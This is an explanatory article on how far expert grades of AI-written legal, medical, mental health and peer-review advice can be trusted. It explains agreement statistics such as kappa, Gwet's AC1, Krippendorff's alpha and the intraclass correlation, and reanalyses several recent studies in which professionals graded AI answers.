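# How reliably experts grade AI-written professional advice

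## What expert grading is and how agreement is measured

Expert grading of AI advice means asking doctors, lawyers or other professionals to judge the quality of an AI model's answers. Developers and researchers use the grades to decide which models are safe, which give better advice than people do and which are ready for use. How far the grades can be trusted depends on whether experts agree about the same answer and, if they don't, why. They may share their profession's standard but sometimes misapply it, or they may hold incompatible standards, in which case the panel's average score doesn't represent any expert's opinion.

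In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers graded AI answers to thirty legal tasks. One task was to summarise how the US Anti-Kickback Statute defines "remuneration" and explain how the definition might apply to a client's patient assistance programme, which helps people afford their drugs. The statute makes it a crime to pay for business that federal health programmes such as Medicare fund, so the client needs to know whether its help could count as such a payment.

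A grader can look up whether such a memo quotes the definition correctly and whether the cases it cites exist, but the rest is a matter of judgment. One careful lawyer might tell the client to restructure the programme, while another might tell it to carry on and document its reasons, and both memos could be good work. Nobody can write down in advance every text that would deserve full marks. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal writing, makes this point about open-ended legal answers in general.

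Professional advice has no answer key, and its outcomes do not supply one. Yang and colleagues give the example of court briefs, where a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win because the law already favours its side. The problem is worse in mental health care. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that one reply may help one person and harm another, the effects take months or years to show, and no biological test settles whether the reply was good. Evaluation therefore relies on the opinions of people who do the work for a living.

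### Three ways to ask for a grade

Studies ask experts to grade in three ways. The simplest uses a rubric, a list of criteria that the grader marks as met or not met, as physicians did for the medical dataset HealthBench. A rubric can also assign points to its criteria. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* used rubrics that added points for elements of structure, style and substance and deducted points for invented or irrelevant material.

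Experts who score on a scale rate how good an answer is. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists score 360 AI-written replies to mental health prompts on eight factors, using five-point scales. German law examiners grade a whole case solution from 0 to 18.

In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers and picks the better one without scoring either. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, sixteen US law professors judged 2,918 anonymised pairs of answers to questions from contracts courses. The usual summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons that an answer or its author won. A win doesn't show that an answer is good, since the better of two dangerous answers still wins. To rank answers from these choices, analysts often use the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which gives every answer a strength and sets the probability that A beats B at A's strength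 divided by the sum of the two strengths. They find the strengths that make the observed choices most probable, then rank the answers by strength.

### Agreement on yes-or-no grades

Inter-rater reliability is the general name for how closely different graders of the same answers agree. Suppose two graders, A and B, each mark 100 answers as acceptable or not:

| | B: acceptable | B: not acceptable | Total |
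|---|---|---|---|
| A: acceptable | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| A: not acceptable | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Percent agreement, written $p_a$, is the share of answers on which the two marks match. Here it is (80 + 5) / 100 = 0.85. But two graders can match often by chance, even without reading the answers. *Assessing Agreement Using Cohen's Kappa* gives the example of two observers who each approve 80% of cases at random and still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68).

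Jacob Cohen proposed the standard correction in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). His kappa is the agreement above chance, as a share of the most that was possible above chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement that two graders would reach if each handed out marks blindly, at his or her own usual rate. Grader A accepts 90% and grader B 85%, so $p_e$ = 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. Chance alone would have produced 78 matches; the graders had 22 more to win and won 7 of them. (For panels of more than two, many studies report Fleiss' kappa, a 1971 extension of a close relative of Cohen's measure.)

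The statistician Kilem Gwet thought this correction far too harsh when most cases fall into one category. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, starts from a different picture of chance. Graders know the right mark for most cases and guess only on some, so agreement by luck can arise only where at least one of them is guessing. A guess between two categories produces a match half the time. For the share of cases that involve guessing, which nobody can observe, Gwet substitutes $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the proportion of "acceptable" marks averaged over both graders. This quantity is 1 when the marks divide evenly and shrinks towards 0 as they pile up on one side. Multiplying the two gives the chance term of his coefficient, AC1:

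$$AC_1 = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = 2p(1-p)$$

In the example $p$ is 0.875, so $p_e$ is about 0.22 and AC1 is (0.85 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22), or about 0.81.

For the same hundred answers, raw agreement is 0.85, kappa is 0.32 and AC1 is 0.81. Kappa and AC1 use the same formula except for the chance term. Both chance terms equal 0.5 when the marks are evenly split. As the marks become more lopsided, kappa's chance term rises towards 1, because two graders who pass nearly everything will nearly always match, while AC1's falls towards 0. If the graders had still agreed on 85 answers but accepted about half of them (43 joint acceptances, 42 joint rejections, and 15 disagreements split 8 and 7), both coefficients would have been 0.70.

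Gwet gives a more extreme example, in which two raters sort 125 people, agree on 118 positives, agree on no negatives and split on the remaining seven. They agree in 94% of cases, but Scott's pi, a statistic closely related to kappa, is slightly below zero, while AC1 is 0.94. The effect also occurs in less extreme cases. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear once one outcome accounts for more than about 60% of cases. Current AI models give acceptable answers to most questions, so grades of AI advice will often pass that threshold.

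Both coefficients are correct, but they suit different purposes. Grader B rejected 15 answers, and grader A rejected only 5 of those. If the grades are meant to catch bad advice, that is weak agreement, and 0.32 conveys it much better than 0.81. If the concern is how often a second opinion would change the verdict on a randomly chosen answer, the 15% disagreement rate measures that directly, and AC1 is closer to the corresponding 85% agreement rate. Readers need the pass rate as well as the coefficient to tell these situations apart.

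The verbal labels for these numbers add to the confusion. A widely used scale calls kappa values around 0.5 "moderate" and values around 0.7 "substantial". For one set of clinical ratings of personality disorder, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the same agreement would be called moderate under kappa and substantial under AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the scale this way because values of the two coefficients are not comparable.

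### Krippendorff's alpha

Large grading projects rarely have two graders who both read everything. Klaus Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of graders, with gaps in the data and with grades of any type, from categories to scores. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between marks that different graders gave to the same answer. $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two marks in the whole collection, regardless of answer. Alpha is 1 when graders always match, 0 when marks on the same answer differ as much as marks picked at random, and negative when they differ more than that. With two graders, the 100 answers have 200 marks, 175 of them "acceptable" and 25 not, so $D_e$ is about 0.22. $D_o$ is 0.15, which gives an alpha of 0.32. Alpha is close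 to kappa here because its chance term responds to an uneven split of marks in the same way.

When experts give scores instead of ticks, the analyst decides how much a near miss counts. One rule treats any mismatch as total. Another weights each mismatch by the squared distance between the scores, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. In Krippendorff's worked example, which has four observers and twelve items, the same ratings yield an alpha of 0.74 under the first rule and 0.85 under the second. An alpha for a five-point scale therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule the study used.

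### Agreement on scores: the intraclass correlation

For scales, the most common measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Scores in a grading study vary for several reasons. The answers differ in quality, some graders are stricter than others, and there is a remainder made up of slips, moods and one grader's particular reaction to one answer. The ICC is the share of the total variation that comes from real differences between the answers. Writing $\sigma^2$ for a variance:

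$$ICC_{agreement} = \frac{\sigma^2_{answers}}{\sigma^2_{answers} + \sigma^2_{graders} + \sigma^2_{remainder}}$$

This is the absolute-agreement form, in which a strict grader counts as a source of error. The consistency form leaves $\sigma^2_{graders}$ out of the denominator and measures only how closely graders agree on the order of the answers and the gaps between them. If one grader scores three answers 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, consistency is a perfect 1.00 and absolute agreement is 0.67.

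Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out how to estimate these quantities, and added a second choice that matters at least as much: whether the figure describes one grader's score or the mean score of all $k$ graders. Their formulas start from an analysis of variance, which yields a mean square (a measure of spread) between answers, $B$, one between graders, $J$, and one for the remainder, $E$. With $n$ answers, their example of four judges and six targets gives:

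| Form | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, single grader | $(B-E)\,/\,[B+(k-1)E+k(J-E)/n]$ | 0.29 |
| Consistency, single grader | $(B-E)\,/\,[B+(k-1)E]$ | 0.71 |
| Agreement, mean of four | $(B-E)\,/\,[B+(J-E)/n]$ | 0.62 |
| Consistency, mean of four | $(B-E)\,/\,B$ | 0.91 |

The same 24 scores can therefore give a coefficient of 0.29 or 0.91, depending on which form researchers use. Shrout and Fleiss complained that researchers often fail to say which form they used, and the complaint still applies.

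The right form of ICC depends on how the scores will be used. If a medical chatbot must score 4 out of 5 to be released, a strict grader could change the decision, so absolute agreement is needed. It is also needed if different graders score different models, since a model could lose because its graders were stricter. If one fixed set of graders scores every model and only the ranking counts, consistency is enough. Comparing the two forms is also a simple check on the graders. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) note in *Intraclass correlation* that a consistency ICC clearly above the agreement ICC is a sign of systematic differences between graders.

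Every version of the ICC shares a weakness with kappa. Because it is a ratio, it falls when the answers are more alike, even if the graders are just as careful. For example, if the graders are equally strict and the remainder variance is 0.5, the ICC is 0.80 when answers range from terrible to excellent (a variance of 2), but 0.33 when they all come from good models and differ little (a variance of 0.25). A low ICC on the answers of several strong models may therefore mean that the graders are erratic, or only that the answers are similar in quality.

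### What averaging does

Panels usually report a mean, and a mean of several graders is steadier than any of them alone. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If one grader has reliability $r$, the mean of $m$ comparable graders has reliability

$$R_m = \frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

In a 1968 study that Nagl recounts, seventeen US law professors graded the same exam essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the mean of all seventeen had a reliability of 0.96. The Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a mean grade from the number of graders and the reliability of one, also gives 0.96. By the same formula, the mean of three professors' grades would have had a reliability of about 0.81. If a single grader's reliability were 0.30, it would take ten graders to reach that level.

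The higher figure applies to the panel's average rating, not to any one member's. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study of interpersonal warmth in which the mean ratings of thirty observers had a reliability of 0.90, while a single observer's ratings had a reliability below 0.30. The researcher reported the first number but then drew conclusions about individual observers. Readers make the same error if they infer from an expert panel's high reliability that one doctor's verdict on one reply is dependable.

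The formula also depends on the graders being "comparable". Averaging reduces random differences between graders, but it does not remove anything they share, including biases. The formula counts whatever they share as real quality in the answers.

### Severity, halo and validity

Two habits of graders recur in this research: severity and the halo effect. Severity is a grader's steady tendency to score lower than others do, and leniency is the opposite. Severity lowers absolute agreement without affecting consistency, and analysts can estimate it for each grader separately, for instance with many-facet Rasch models. The halo effect is the influence of an overall impression on scores that are supposed to be separate. For example, a psychiatrist who finds a reply cold may mark it down for safety as well. Halo is harder to spot than severity because eight scores that appear to measure different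 qualities may all reflect the same impression. If two graders share that impression, their agreement rises on all eight.

Validity is the degree to which a grade measures the quality it is meant to measure. Agreement among graders cannot establish it. In an invented example, three physicians grade twenty chatbot replies to patients, and all accept the same twelve and reject the same eight. Percent agreement, kappa, AC1 and alpha all equal 1. One of the accepted replies went to a man with a sore knee who mentioned, halfway through a long message, that he takes lithium. The reply was kind and clear, but it recommended a course of ibuprofen, which can raise lithium in the blood to toxic levels. All three physicians missed the mention of lithium and graded the reply wrongly. Adding ten more graders who also missed it would only make the wrong grade more reliable. If a pharmacist joined the panel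 and rejected the reply, the coefficients would drop even though the grading had improved.

Raters in real studies can also agree on ratings that measure the intended quality poorly. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models rate social media comments on a questionnaire about hate speech. The models agreed well on the item about violence, with an alpha of 0.76, but the steps of that item's response scale were out of order, so a higher response did not reliably indicate more of the quality being measured. Among human graders, Nagl cites studies in which grades rose with legible handwriting and with legal jargon. Two graders who both favor jargon will agree a little more because of it.

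Agreement still matters, because if single grades are mostly noise, they cannot measure quality or anything else. A low coefficient is therefore a warning about any verdict that rests on one grader. A high coefficient rules out that problem but does not show that the grades measure quality.

### How much experts disagree about human work

How often experts disagree about human work gives a baseline for their disagreement about AI advice. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) collects some of the medical figures. In one study, pathologists who read breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% on atypia, the borderline category of abnormal cells that are not cancer. The study compared their diagnoses with those a small expert panel had agreed on, so the figures measure how well pathologists matched the panel and are weaker evidence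 of how well they matched one another.

The field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, measured agreement between clinicians. Across 23 diagnoses, reliability ranged from very good (a kappa between 0.60 and 0.79) to unacceptable (a kappa below 0.20). Major depression, one of the most familiar conditions, had a kappa of 0.28 even though the manual lists criteria for diagnosing it.

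Agreement looks no better in law. Nagl reports on fifteen scripts from a German mock exam, each graded by fifteen or sixteen correctors who had the model solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale of 0 to 18. This range overstates the typical disagreement between two graders, because ranges tend to widen as graders are added. If the grades were normally distributed, a gap of that size among fifteen graders implies that two picked at random would differ by about two points, which can still decide whether a script near the pass mark passes.

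Disagreement within a panel grading AI advice may therefore reflect only how much members of that profession ordinarily disagree. Jafari and colleagues expect clinicians to disagree about AI replies in mental health at least as much as they did in diagnostic studies, because the clinicians in those studies had access to a patient's history and presentation, while someone grading a chatbot has only a few paragraphs of text.

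## The case that expert panels apply a shared professional standard

People who trust expert panels think professionals often disagree because they apply a shared standard imperfectly. On this view, individual grades scatter around a verdict that most of the profession would accept on reflection. The view is most persuasive where a question has no answer key. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, for example, includes a question about why contract law lets the parties fix their own damages in advance, when assessing a loss looks like a job for a court. Two good answers could take opposite sides, because their quality depends on how well they weigh the competing reasons. The people best able to judge that are those who teach and practise contract law. If nearly all of them would choose the same answer after some thought, it is hard to say what could make the other one better legal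 reasoning.

Much of professional work consists of choices such as how to frame an argument or how much doubt to express to a client. For those choices, the considered preference of practitioners is arguably the only standard. This reasoning does not extend to matters of fact, such as whether a drug is safe for a particular patient. It also covers less of the contracts example than it seems to, because whether students learn more from one answer than from another is a question of fact, and professors can be mistaken about it.

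Most studies report agreement among graders as a check on reliability. The contracts study also used it as evidence that the professors drew on a common standard when they preferred the AI's answers, since the preference has to be shared to reflect such a standard.

### Sixteen contracts professors

All sixteen professors taught first-year contracts from the same casebook. They submitted questions like those students bring to office hours, and the researchers chose forty, ten of each of four types: recall of a case or code provision, recall of doctrine, hypotheticals (applying the law to invented facts) and policy. Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written. The researchers told them to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid research. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, both Google systems, answered the same questions. NotebookLM runs largely on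 Gemini and could consult the casebook. The researchers told both systems to keep to the length of a typical human answer.

The professors then acted as judges. Each saw a question with two unlabelled answers and chose the one they would rather give to a student. Judges never saw their own answers and could not declare a tie, but they could flag any answer as bad enough to harm learning. Together they made 2,918 choices.

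The AI answers won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors' answers. Gemini won 75.92% and NotebookLM 74.75%, and the margin was similar for all four types of question. Only one professor's answers won more than half of their comparisons with AI answers. On average, 3.53% of the judges of an AI answer flagged it for harm, compared with 12.06% for a professor's answer. The averages for individual professors ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%.

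Every professor chose the AI answers over a colleague's more often than not. The professor least drawn to the AI answers did so 56% of the time, and the median professor 75.81% of the time. The researchers also found no tendency for stronger professors to choose differently, measuring each professor's strength by how often their own answers had won. They checked this in case the AI answers were good enough to please an average teacher but not the best ones.

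That null result is weaker evidence than it appears. With sixteen judges, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate difference between strong and weak judges. The measure of quality is also circular for this purpose, because a professor who taught contracts well but in an unusual way would have lost comparisons for that reason and been counted as a weak judge.

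The professors also wrote quickly, as if a line of students were waiting outside the door, so a 75% win rate over their answers doesn't imply the same rate against the best explanations they could write. Unfamiliar topics don't explain the result, since the win rates barely changed when the researchers excluded answers on subjects that the professor who wrote them didn't teach or had to look up.

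The panel was also unusually likely to agree. The researchers invited all sixty professors who had recently taught from the casebook. Of the sixteen who took part, 38% came from the fourteen top-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of the sixty invited. The paper also has sixteen law-professor co-authors from fourteen schools, the same numbers as the panel, so the judges appear to be co-authors of the study. Three of them wrote the casebook. The researchers accept that they measured this group's standard, which contracts teachers in general may not share.

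### Do the professors agree on anything besides liking AI answers?

Two people who both choose the AI three times in four will often make the same choice even if their tastes have nothing else in common. The researchers therefore tested whether the professors agreed more often than this shared liking required. They used the comparisons between Gemini and a professor that at least two judges had seen. For one such pair of answers, let $K$ be the number of judges and $c$ the number who chose Gemini. If the judges are matched up in every possible way, the share of matches in which both made the same choice is

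$$A = 1 - \frac{2c(K-c)}{K(K-1)}$$

The researchers compared this with a lower bound,

$$L = \left|1 - \frac{2c}{K}\right|$$

which they describe as the smallest agreement consistent with the AI's win rate. They averaged both quantities for each question. Observed agreement tended to be well above the bound, and they concluded that the professors shared a standard that went beyond a liking for AI answers.

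The bound is too low to support that conclusion. Suppose two professors each judge 100 pairs and each choose the AI's answer in 76 of them. They agree least often if they never choose the human answer in the same pair. They then disagree on 48 pairs and agree on 52, which matches the 0.52 given by the formula for $L$. If they chose independently, they would be expected to agree on 0.76 × 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.24, or about 63.5% of pairs. Agreement of 60% would therefore be above the bound but below the level expected by chance.

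The test looks worse still when applied to single pairs of answers, as the paper's supplement does before averaging. $A$ and $L$ come from the same count of votes, and $A$ can never be smaller than $L$. With two or three judges, the two are always equal. With four judges, both are 1 if the vote is unanimous and 0.5 if it is three to one. They differ only when the vote splits two-two, which makes $A$ 0.33 and $L$ 0. In a panel of four, all the apparent evidence of a shared standard therefore comes from the pairs on which the judges were most divided. Four judges who tossed coins would average 0.50 on $A$ and about 0.38 on $L$, and would pass the test. A panel of four is realistic here, because the professors made 2,918 choices over 754 pairs, an average of about four per pair.

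Independent choice is a better benchmark. Two judges who each independently picked Gemini at its win rate of 75.92% would agree 63.4% of the time. The last column below gives kappa, calculated from the observed agreement. The second column gives the number of questions, out of ten, that their writers had labelled as having a clear answer.

| Type of question | Clear answer | Observed agreement | Agreement above chance |
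|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Recall of a case or code | 9 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Recall of doctrine | 6 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Hypotheticals | 8 | 0.65 | 0.04 |

These figures use one win rate for all questions, whereas the supplement works question by question. A separate chance level for each question would be higher on average and would further reduce the figures in the last column. The single rate is more generous to the researchers and probably fairer, because if every professor can see that Gemini has answered a particular question badly, their agreement should count as a sign of a common standard.

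For three of the four question types, then, the professors agreed little more than independent judges with the same liking for AI answers would have. Policy questions are the exception, and they support the shared-standard view. Only one of the ten had a clear answer, so the professors can't have agreed simply by checking the answers against the law. Hypotheticals are harder for the view to explain, because the researchers treat them as the model case of legal judgment, yet agreement on them was close to chance. Ten questions of each type are too few to draw a strong conclusion from this contrast.

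The paper does not directly address this objection. The researchers mention that a rescaled correlation between judges also supports their conclusion, but they give no figures for it. A defender could still argue that the correction for chance removes too much. If the AI answers really are better by the professors' common standard, that standard produces the shared preference for them, yet kappa counts much of that agreement as chance. Gwet's AC1, which corrects less for chance, would put the same agreement at about 0.45 to 0.64. But a shared bias would produce the same agreement. Longer answers, for instance, won more often, although length and the other textual features the researchers measured did not account for all of the AI's advantage.

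The professors' own answers provide much stronger evidence of a shared standard than the comparison with the bound does. If the judges had nothing in common except a liking for AI, every professor should have beaten the AI about a quarter of the time. Instead, their win rates ran from 2.96% to 51.15%, a much wider spread than luck would give over so many comparisons. Judges were also more likely to choose a colleague's answer over the AI's when that answer had done well with the other judges. So the panel did have some common way of telling a good human answer from a poor one.

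A real but weak common standard fits all of these results, and averaging can compensate for that weakness. A dependable verdict on one pair of answers (a reliability of 0.80) would take about seven professors for a policy question and around ninety for a hypothetical, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. The overall win rate pools thousands of choices, so it can be trusted as a measure of what this panel prefers, even though one professor's choice between two answers reveals very little.

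### Expert graders in 44 occupations

The noise may be partly due to speed. In a pilot of the contracts study, each choice took about 45 seconds, which is hardly enough for the considered preference the argument requires. Grading was much more demanding in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on work from 44 occupations. Its tasks call for finished products such as slide decks and spreadsheets, and take a professional about seven hours on average.

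The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and averaged fourteen. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and complete training. OpenAI recruited additional experts from the same occupations to grade the results, though the paper does not set out separate requirements for them. Graders received the request and its reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work and gave detailed reasons. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model completed each of 220 tasks three times, and three graders compared each result with the human professional's version, giving nine comparisons per model on each task.

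The experts' agreement with one another averaged 71%, on a measure that gives partial credit. A grader's verdict counts as 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is one minus the difference between their verdicts, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. An average of 71% could mean that 71% of paired verdicts matched and the rest were opposed, or that 42% matched and 58% were half a point apart.

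Patwardhan and colleagues did not correct the figure for chance. They considered kappa and Krippendorff's alpha less directly applicable because the verdicts fall on an ordered scale. This objection is fair for ordinary kappa, but alpha can handle ordered scales and could have given the same half credit for near misses.

The correction for chance agreement is larger when one side wins most of the comparisons. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so graders choosing independently would have agreed a little over 50% of the time. The much weaker GPT-4o won 12.5%, which raises that figure to about 78% if ties were rare. As this would predict, reported agreement was highest for the weaker models. Agreement of 71% gives a kappa-style value of about 0.42 if chance agreement was 50% overall, or about 0.27 if it was 60%. The lawyers' figure for policy questions lies within that range.

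A follow-up exercise by OpenAI gives a rough check on how far experts agree. OpenAI took the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how bad the failures were. In 23% of the ratings, the second expert judged the model's work to be the better of the two. If second opinions were unrelated to the first verdicts, about 39% should have favoured the model, since that was its overall win rate. The drop from 39% to 23% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.41. The comparison is loose because the second group chose among descriptions of a failure instead of repeating the original ranking.

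These experts had an hour or more per comparison and the source material in front of them, and they still disagreed often, so haste can't be the main reason experts disagree about AI work in general. But their agreement was clearly better than chance, and it held across occupations with little in common. This is what we would expect if experts share a standard but each applies it unevenly. However, the graders may sometimes have recognised a model by its style, so some of their agreement could reflect a shared attitude to AI.

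### Former journal editors and peer reviews

Academic peer review is also professional advice, since a reviewer tells an author what is wrong with a paper and how to improve it. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with an unusually strong set of human ones. The 134 human reviews, covering 124 manuscripts, were collected between 2019 and 2026. They came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside specialists well to comment on draft papers before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% had rated their review as high or very high in quality.

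Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search. An AI judge from a different company preferred the AI review to the human one in every pair. Three former editors of leading journals, who did not know that either review came from an AI model, compared ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgments (Turner 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*).

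The editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 votes. This shows that they mostly preferred the AI reviews in this small sample, but it gives little evidence about whether they share a standard. If three editors each chose the AI review 87% of the time, independently of one another, any two of them would agree about 77% of the time. The editors' actual agreement depends on how the four votes for human reviews were distributed. If those votes fell on four different pairs of reviews, the editors agreed 73% of the time, slightly less than chance. If three of them fell on one pair, because all the editors recognised the same outstanding human review, agreement was 93%. Corrected for chance, agreement could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.71.

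The editors may also have agreed because the researchers gave them a standard. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, the editors and the AI judge both used rapidPeer's criteria. Musgrave, an academic who reviews for political science journals, objects to this in *The Machine Starts*. Musgrave also objects that the judges compared the reviews without seeing the manuscripts, and so were grading form. Without the manuscript, an editor can tell whether a criticism is specific and clear, but often can't tell whether it is right.

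To check this, King and Worthington also gave the AI judge the full manuscript. It still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. This result largely answers the objection for the AI judge. It does less to answer it for the three editors, whose preferences are the evidence about a professional standard.

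Other panels have reached mixed verdicts on AI reviews. King and Worthington cite a study of forty manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who did not know the source of the reviews rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. They also cite a comparison based on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. The studies used different models and measures, so they don't show that editors in different fields want different things.

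The best support for the editors' preference comes from a check that didn't depend on their judgment. King and Worthington compared the claims in each review with the manuscript and found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. They found no invented sources in the AI reviews. But accuracy is only part of what makes a review good. Musgrave argues that the best human reviewers pick out the few problems that matter most and leave out the minor ones, and a count of incorrect claims can't measure that.

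## The case that expert grades reflect incompatible schools of practice

Averaging grades works when graders are judging the same thing and err in different directions. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski recalls a livestock competition in which the average guess at an ox's weight was 1,197 lb and the true weight was 1,198 lb. People who distrust expert panels doubt that professional advice has a correct grade in the way an ox has a true weight. They think qualified experts hold different, defensible ideas of good advice, and that each may grade accurately by their own standard.

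Suppose a chatbot urges a distressed man to see a therapist but never mentions that it is a machine. One psychiatrist thinks the referral is enough and gives the reply 4 out of 5 for respecting professional boundaries. Another thinks an AI must always tell such a person that it is not a professional, and gives it 2. The average of 3 matches neither psychiatrist's view, because on the rubric that Jafari and colleagues used in their mental health study, a 3 describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still a little too directive.

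A bigger panel would make the mean score steadier, but the score would still depend on whom the researchers recruited. If a share $s$ of the graders hold the strict rule, the mean is $4 - 2s$, which is 3.33 when a third of the panel is strict and 2.67 when two thirds are. For users, a strict rule may reduce over-reliance on chatbots but drive away those who have no other support, while a lax one may leave some confused about what they are talking to. Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice that nobody has openly made.

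The fact that an average matches nobody's judgment proves little, though. Perhaps nobody in the crowd guessed its average of 1,197 lb. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) reports that none of the thirteen radiologists who diagnosed 427 images agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases, and concludes that the majority represented hardly any of them. But if each radiologist had misread one image in ten, and not the same ones, the majority would also have matched none of them and would have been more accurate than any. To show that an average is meaningless, one has to show that the experts would stand by their different grades after hearing each other's reasons.

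### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues make the fullest attempt to show this. They wrote prompts about ten risks, such as encouraging suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, and varied how ill the person was and how openly they described it. In one prompt, a heavy drinker hints that his after-work routine has become more elaborate, while in another, a heavy drinker complains about drinking and hangovers. They collected 90 answers each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2.

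Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences. Each then scored all the answers alone, without knowing which model had written them. The table gives each psychiatrist's mean score, the ICC for a single grader (absolute agreement) and Krippendorff's alpha.

| Factor | A | B | C | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
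| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
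| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Every factor has an ICC below 0.40, which is poor by a common guideline. Even the mean of all three psychiatrists' scores has a reliability of only 0.223 on boundaries and 0.556 on active listening.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about psychosis, suicide and self-harm. Their scores were on average 0.602 points from the panel's mean for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. This order is worrying, but the differences are small. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is about 0.14 points, with a confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.256.

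Stanford University's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* (2026), a summary for the public, goes further than the scores support when it reports that experts rarely agree on what is safe. All three psychiatrists' average harm scores were close to 4 or higher, and a 4 for severity means minor omissions that are very unlikely to hurt anyone. The ICC is low partly because most answers received similar, fairly good scores.

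After the grading, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three outlooks. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and mostly passed replies that could not. B cared about whether the person would go on to seek help, and so considered a safe reply a failure if it was cold enough to make someone close the chat. C stressed the person's culture and circumstances, information that is usually unavailable to a chatbot. The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists applied coherent but incompatible frameworks, and that forcing them to agree would require at least one of them to give up a clinical philosophy.

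### Do the scores show a conflict of principle?

Much of the statistical evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Jafari and colleagues treat the negative alpha on boundaries as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. The psychiatrists' average scores did differ, with C at 2.13 and A at 3.82, but their scores may not have moved in opposite directions from one answer to the next. Alpha can't distinguish between these two patterns.

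Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, shows that Krippendorff's alpha with squared distances is the intraclass correlation (ICC) of a model in which a score consists of an overall mean, the answer's quality and error. The model has no term for a grader's severity, so a steady gap between graders counts as error on every answer. Liljequist and colleagues call this form of the ICC invalid and misleading when graders differ steadily in level.

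Graders can agree completely about which answers are better and still produce a negative alpha. In an invented case, two graders give 4 to the weaker half of a set of answers and 5 to the better half, while a third gives 2 and 3. For marks on the same answer, the squared distances between the three pairs of graders are 0, 4 and 4, an average of 2.67. The average for any two marks in the whole set is about 2.28. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2.67/2.28, or −0.17, not far from the −0.203 that Jafari and colleagues found.

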